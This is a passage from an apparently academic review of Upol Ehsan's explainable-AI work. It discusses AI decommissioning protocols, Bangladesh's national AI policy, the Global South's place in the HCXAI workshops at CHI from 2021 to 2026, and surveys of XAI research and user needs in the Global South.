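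Frimpong (2026) arrives at a similar idea in *AI Debris* without citing Ehsan. Frimpong defines AI debris as the technical, institutional and social residue of a withdrawn system and sorts it into six kinds: lost legitimacy, unassigned accountability, lost human skill, contaminated data, leftover procedures, and unremedied harm to disadvantaged groups. The main practical contribution is the AI Debris Decommissioning Protocol, a checklist of thirteen steps, each with documents that an auditor could ask to see. An organization first defines what triggers withdrawal. It then saves the system's outputs and decision logs, records what the system was for, and reviews incidents. Next it checks for contaminated data, leftover routines, lost skills, and damage to trust or fairness. Finally, it gives people a way to challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, makes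 corrections, communicates with the public, and archives the lessons.

This is much more specific than anything Ehsan has proposed for the period after withdrawal. The avenue of appeal would have mattered most to exam students left with a harsh grade. But the checklist might have missed the ranking's effect. Frimpong's test for contaminated data is whether records still contain classifications that the withdrawn system produced, and teachers, not the formula, produced the grades that the ranking had affected. To catch the imprint that Ehsan and colleagues cared about most, an auditor would need to follow the protocol's broader wording and check whether the system altered an institution's data.

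Frimpong recognizes that few organizations would volunteer to document their own failures, and expects the protocol to work only if regulators or large customers require it and offer some protection to those who report honestly. Otherwise the organizations with the least to hide would be the ones to adopt it. The paper's two cases are Amazon's abandoned hiring tool and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. A parliamentary inquiry established much of what happened in the Dutch case. Frimpong does not discuss the Global South, where the people harmed may have no regulator or large customer with influence over a foreign supplier.

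### AI policy in Bangladesh

Ehsan told Georgia Tech that he wanted his research to "drive policy changes". In January 2025 he spoke with Bangladesh's Channel 24 about how to define AI and how to set limits on its use in the Global South. The Berkman Klein Center quotes him as saying about AI's potential that "we have to mitigate its misuse first". Posner mentioned in 2025 Ehsan's efforts to help develop a national AI strategy in Bangladesh.

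Bangladesh's Information and Communication Technology Division had already published a *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. According to Policy Magazine's *Bangladesh's AI Moment*, almost none of its detailed roadmaps came to anything. A new National AI Policy for 2026–2030 appeared in early 2026, under the interim government. SOAS, a university in London, says that Nazam Laila, who completed a doctorate there, drafted it with leading national experts. There is therefore no basis for crediting Ehsan with influence on the policy, whatever part he played in earlier discussions.

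McGill University's *Governing AI-enabled service delivery in Bangladesh* calls the policy a draft that is moving toward implementation after a change of government. The policy provides for annual reports, a review in 2028 and renewal by 2030. But Policy Magazine points out that the agency meant to carry it out is not yet operating and that nobody has drafted the law needed for its independent oversight committee.

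The policy would make impact assessments mandatory for high-risk AI, which is close to one of Ehsan's remedies. In Pursuit's *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, two former Bangladeshi civil servants doubt that the state can enforce the policy. They compare it to something Brussels might produce and point out that major government databases in Bangladesh cannot exchange information. They object, much as Ehsan does about the exam boards, that the rules assume institutions the country doesn't have.

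Even a well-enforced policy might not apply to a case like the exam grading. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that it involved no sophisticated machine learning, and Cambridge's formula was mostly averages and multiplication. If the law covers only what its drafters recognize as AI, a foreign exam board could use the same formula again without an assessment.

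## The Global South in explainable AI workshops and research, 2021 to 2026

Ehsan has had more say over his own field than over AI policy in Bangladesh. Since 2021 he has led a yearly workshop on HCXAI at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. He and his co-organizers write a proposal for each workshop, and the role they give the Global South has changed from year to year.

### From a welcome to a frontier

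In the 2021 proposal, Ehsan and colleagues welcomed participants from the Global South and anyone else whose voice was underrepresented in XAI, but none of their eight guiding questions was about the Global South. Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues added one in their proposal for 2022, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*. The last of its 13 questions was about which issues in the Global South affect HCXAI and how to address them. In another question, they asked how users' characteristics change what they need from an explanation, and gave education and profession as examples, but not language or country. They still treated place as separate from the theory of who needs an explanation.

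For 2023, the organizers kept the question and added a call for videos of up to 90 seconds. Contributors could imagine a world where the Global South developed most AI, or one where developers drew on indigenous ways of thinking. The organizers hoped to attract artists, activists and policymakers, who often find academic workshops hard to get into.

The 2024 workshop turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2024) asked whether opening the black box was still a realistic goal. Their abstract does not mention the Global South, but neither did the 2021 and 2022 abstracts, so the omission is weak evidence that the theme had receded. The reference list is slightly stronger evidence, since it includes seven works by Ehsan but not the exam study, and none of its titles refers to the Global South.

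The theme was most prominent in 2025, when the organizers named better representation of XAI issues from the Global South as one of four frontiers for the field. The other three were public participation in civic AI, benchmarks for the errors of language models, and closer links with auditing and policy. The subtitle of *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions only those three.

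The 2026 workshop, listed at CHI 2026 as "Re-examining XAI in the Era of Agentic AI", was about AI agents, which plan a task and carry out several steps with outside tools. The organizers' abstract is about the risks of such chains of actions and again has no mention of the Global South. One workshop paper, *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), deals with another group that XAI has neglected. Blind users valued explanations they could talk through, but often blamed themselves when the AI failed.

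Researchers at CHI 2026 addressed the Global South outside Ehsan's workshop. Another workshop, AI Across Cultures, invited researchers, policymakers and community representatives to work on culturally grounded AI. *Building Bridges* (Islam, Mayeesha and Ahmed, 2026) presented a participatory framework for AI accountability in South Asia.

### Who could attend

The first workshop took place online during the pandemic. The organizers planned to stay online in 2022 and 2023 so that participants would not have to pay for travel or get a visa. In 2022 they also cited closed US borders and unequal access to vaccines. They let people with poor internet connections record their talks in advance, saved the sessions for later viewing, and ran discussions on the chat platform Discord so that people could reply in their own time. According to the organizers, nobody missed any of the first two workshops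 for technical reasons.

The organizers also moved the workshop's date. CHI clashed with Ramadan and Eid every year from 2021 to 2023. Because the 2022 workshop was online, they could hold it after Eid, on May 12 and 13, the week after CHI ended.

Some obstacles remained. At least one author of each accepted paper still had to register for a day of the conference. The hours also became less convenient for South Asia. The 2021 plan was to start at 9 a.m. US Eastern time, which is 7 p.m. in Dhaka. For 2022, Ehsan and his fellow organizers proposed 1 to 5 p.m. Eastern, or 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Dhaka, though they planned to settle the final time with participants. They said earlier participants had preferred these hours. But those participants had been able to attend, so their preferences were a poor guide to what would suit people who hadn't.

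The organizers expected about 30 people at the first workshop in 2021, but more than 100 came, from over 14 countries. The first two workshops together drew over 220 people from over 18 countries. The organizers report strong attendance from the Global South but give no number, and the country totals do not show which countries were represented or how many people came from each.

The organizers worked mostly in North America and Europe. The eight in 2021 had posts in the United States, Britain, Germany and Austria, and the eight in 2022 had posts in the United States, Canada, Germany and Austria. In 2022 they called themselves "a global team", which overstated the range of places where they worked, although people may work far from where they come from, as Ehsan's case shows.

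One paper from the 2022 workshop, *Grounding Explainability Within the Context of Global South in XAI*, directly addressed the question about the Global South. Singh, Slupczynski and colleagues (2022) asked what explainability could mean for poor and often illiterate people in rural India. One of the four authors was at the University of Delhi, and the others had ties to universities in Germany and Australia. They argued that India's institutions for holding AI systems to account were weak or missing, so researchers had to develop explanations that rural people could understand and use themselves.

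Singh and colleagues planned to redesign an AI system's explanations with people whose livelihoods the system affects, such as farmers who depend on software to distribute seed or calculate a bank loan. They would then test the new explanations in the same community. They had no results yet and wanted feedback on the plan.

Their argument gives a reason, missing from Ehsan's early work, to treat place as more than just another difference between users. But weak institutions could also support the opposite conclusion. If nobody will correct the outdated land record that led to a refused loan, creating a way to appeal might help more than improving the explanation.

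### How much research there is

Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022), who are outside Ehsan's group, checked the claim of neglect more directly in *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*. They searched the ACM Digital Library, arXiv and Google Scholar between August and October 2021, pairing eight phrases for XAI with 24 for the Global South. Of the 208 papers they found, 16 were really about both. Thirteen of these applied a technical XAI method, always with at least some local data. Only three of the 16 involved the intended users, and in only one did the researchers try to deploy their system with them.

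Okolo and colleagues compare the 16 papers with roughly 18,000 on XAI that Google Scholar returned for the same three years. The comparison exaggerates the gap because nobody sorted the 18,000 by hand, but even the 208 papers from the first search would be only about 1% of the 18,000.

The search probably missed some work. It covered only papers in English, and the search terms included India, Kenya and South Africa but not Bangladesh, Brazil or Nigeria. A paper on credit scoring in Dhaka that used none of the general terms, such as "low-income" or "rural", would not have turned up. The choice of search terms may partly explain why six of the 16 papers were about India, though Okolo and colleagues point to the country's many universities and industry laboratories.

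Most of the papers came from institutions in the Global South, so local researchers were already working on XAI, but most of them did not involve the intended users either. This complicates Ehsan's argument, because if distance were the main reason designers overlook people, local researchers should have done better. Training in a field that rewards technical methods may matter as much as distance.

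In one of the exceptions, a team at IBM Research India built a sales forecasting tool with the designers and buyers who would use it at a local fashion house. This was human-centered XAI in the Global South, but its users were professionals deciding what to stock, and they have much in common with the salespeople in Ehsan's research on social transparency.

The figures cover the field up to 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. They are better evidence for what Ehsan was saying when he began the workshops than for any claim about 2026.

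### What users want from an explanation

Okolo and Lin's *Explainable AI in Practice* (2024) reports on interviews held in 2023 with 12 people who worked on AI for social purposes in the Global South. Nine came from Global South countries, and most worked at universities. All 12 thought explainability would help them in their own work, for instance to improve a model or write up results. Some doubted that it would help their users, because they had struggled to explain a model's output to people with little experience of data or digital tools. Many did not use XAI, often because they lacked the expertise or could not easily fit the available tools into their work.

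In *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (2024), Effoduh describes meeting users of AI tools during 20 months of fieldwork in sub-Saharan Africa. Hardly any of them understood the tools or had received an explanation of the results, though some wanted one.

In Kenya, farmers used software that diagnosed sick cattle from photographs. It often classed Boran and Sahiwal cows as undernourished because they are leaner than the Western breeds on which its template of a healthy weight seemed to be based. The farmers suspected that the software didn't suit their animals but couldn't confirm it. If it had explained the template's role, they would have known which diagnoses to doubt, though correcting the diagnoses would have required better data. A farmer with Holsteins, a Western breed, would not have needed that explanation, so in this case the location changed what an explanation had to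 do.

Currency dealers in Abuja, Nigeria, wondered whether they could get the names of the people who had built their forecasting app, so that they could tell customers who was behind the forecasts. This is close to Ehsan's idea of social transparency. In Tanzania, midwives and health workers asked the developers of an ultrasound tool for training, and then explained the tool's results to pregnant women in Swahili.

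Effoduh does not report how many people wanted explanations or test whether explanations improved anyone's decisions. But the examples suggest that the developers who spoke to Okolo and Lin were too quick to link low digital literacy with little need for explanation. Their users may have had little use for a chart of numerical weights but could still have benefited greatly from an explanation by a midwife who understood the machine.

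This problem also occurs in richer countries and among educated people. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), human resources managers who knew little about AI felt they gained little from explanations of a recruiting tool. Some types of explanation worsened their understanding of the tool or had no effect on it.

Researchers often leave such users out of their studies. The online experiment in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), which was about predictive policing, was open only to people highly proficient in English. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) deliberately chose digitally literate, highly educated participants. Both groups in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) were highly educated and used AI often. Three studies are too few to represent the field. A graduate in Dhaka might qualify for all three when a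 farm laborer in the US state of Georgia would not, but requirements like these probably exclude a larger share of people in Bangladesh than in Britain.

For *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (2026), Sultana, Samad and colleagues interviewed 59 students, university teachers and industry professionals and reviewed 35 computing programs. They found almost no teaching of AI ethics, so local graduates may be no more likely than foreign developers to ask who needs an explanation. The July 2026 program of ACM COMPASS, a computing conference, includes a study of how Bangladeshi undergraduates use AI tools outside their studies. Both studies are useful background for research on AI explanations in Bangladesh, but neither tests an explanation.

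### Ehsan's own experiments, and the case for naming a gap

Ehsan's experiments do not fill this gap either, because neither *Expanding Explainability* nor *The Who in Explainable AI*, a 2021 study of people with and without a background in AI, compared countries. Their results cannot show whether an explanation that works in Atlanta also works in Dhaka. Ehsan did his fieldwork on the exams in Bangladesh, but he did not ask people there to try out different explanations.

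Ehsan has the experience to combine the two. He could, for example, show loan applicants in Atlanta and Dhaka the same explanation of a refusal, in their own language, and give half the applicants in each city a way to appeal. If the explanation helped only those who could appeal, institutions would matter more than culture. If it helped applicants in Atlanta but not in Dhaka, even when both could appeal, culture or language would be a more likely reason for the difference.

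Ehsan might reply that naming a gap and bringing people together to work on it are contributions in themselves, and this has some merit. Okolo and colleagues found the 16 papers they reviewed scattered across 15 venues and thought that researchers on the subject might need a dedicated venue. Ehsan's workshop gave them a place to meet every year. The first workshop led to a special issue of a journal, and the organizers say that participants have gone on to write papers together. Singh and colleagues drew on Ehsan and Riedl's 2020 paper to argue that explanations have to fit their social setting.

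The reply is less convincing about naming the gap than about building the community. Okolo and colleagues identified the same gap in 2022 and measured it. A call for attention also has less effect each time the same people repeat it. In 2025, four years after their first invitation, the organizers still listed representation of the Global South as something to improve. If they published how many accepted papers each year came from the Global South or dealt with it, others could judge whether the invitation was working.
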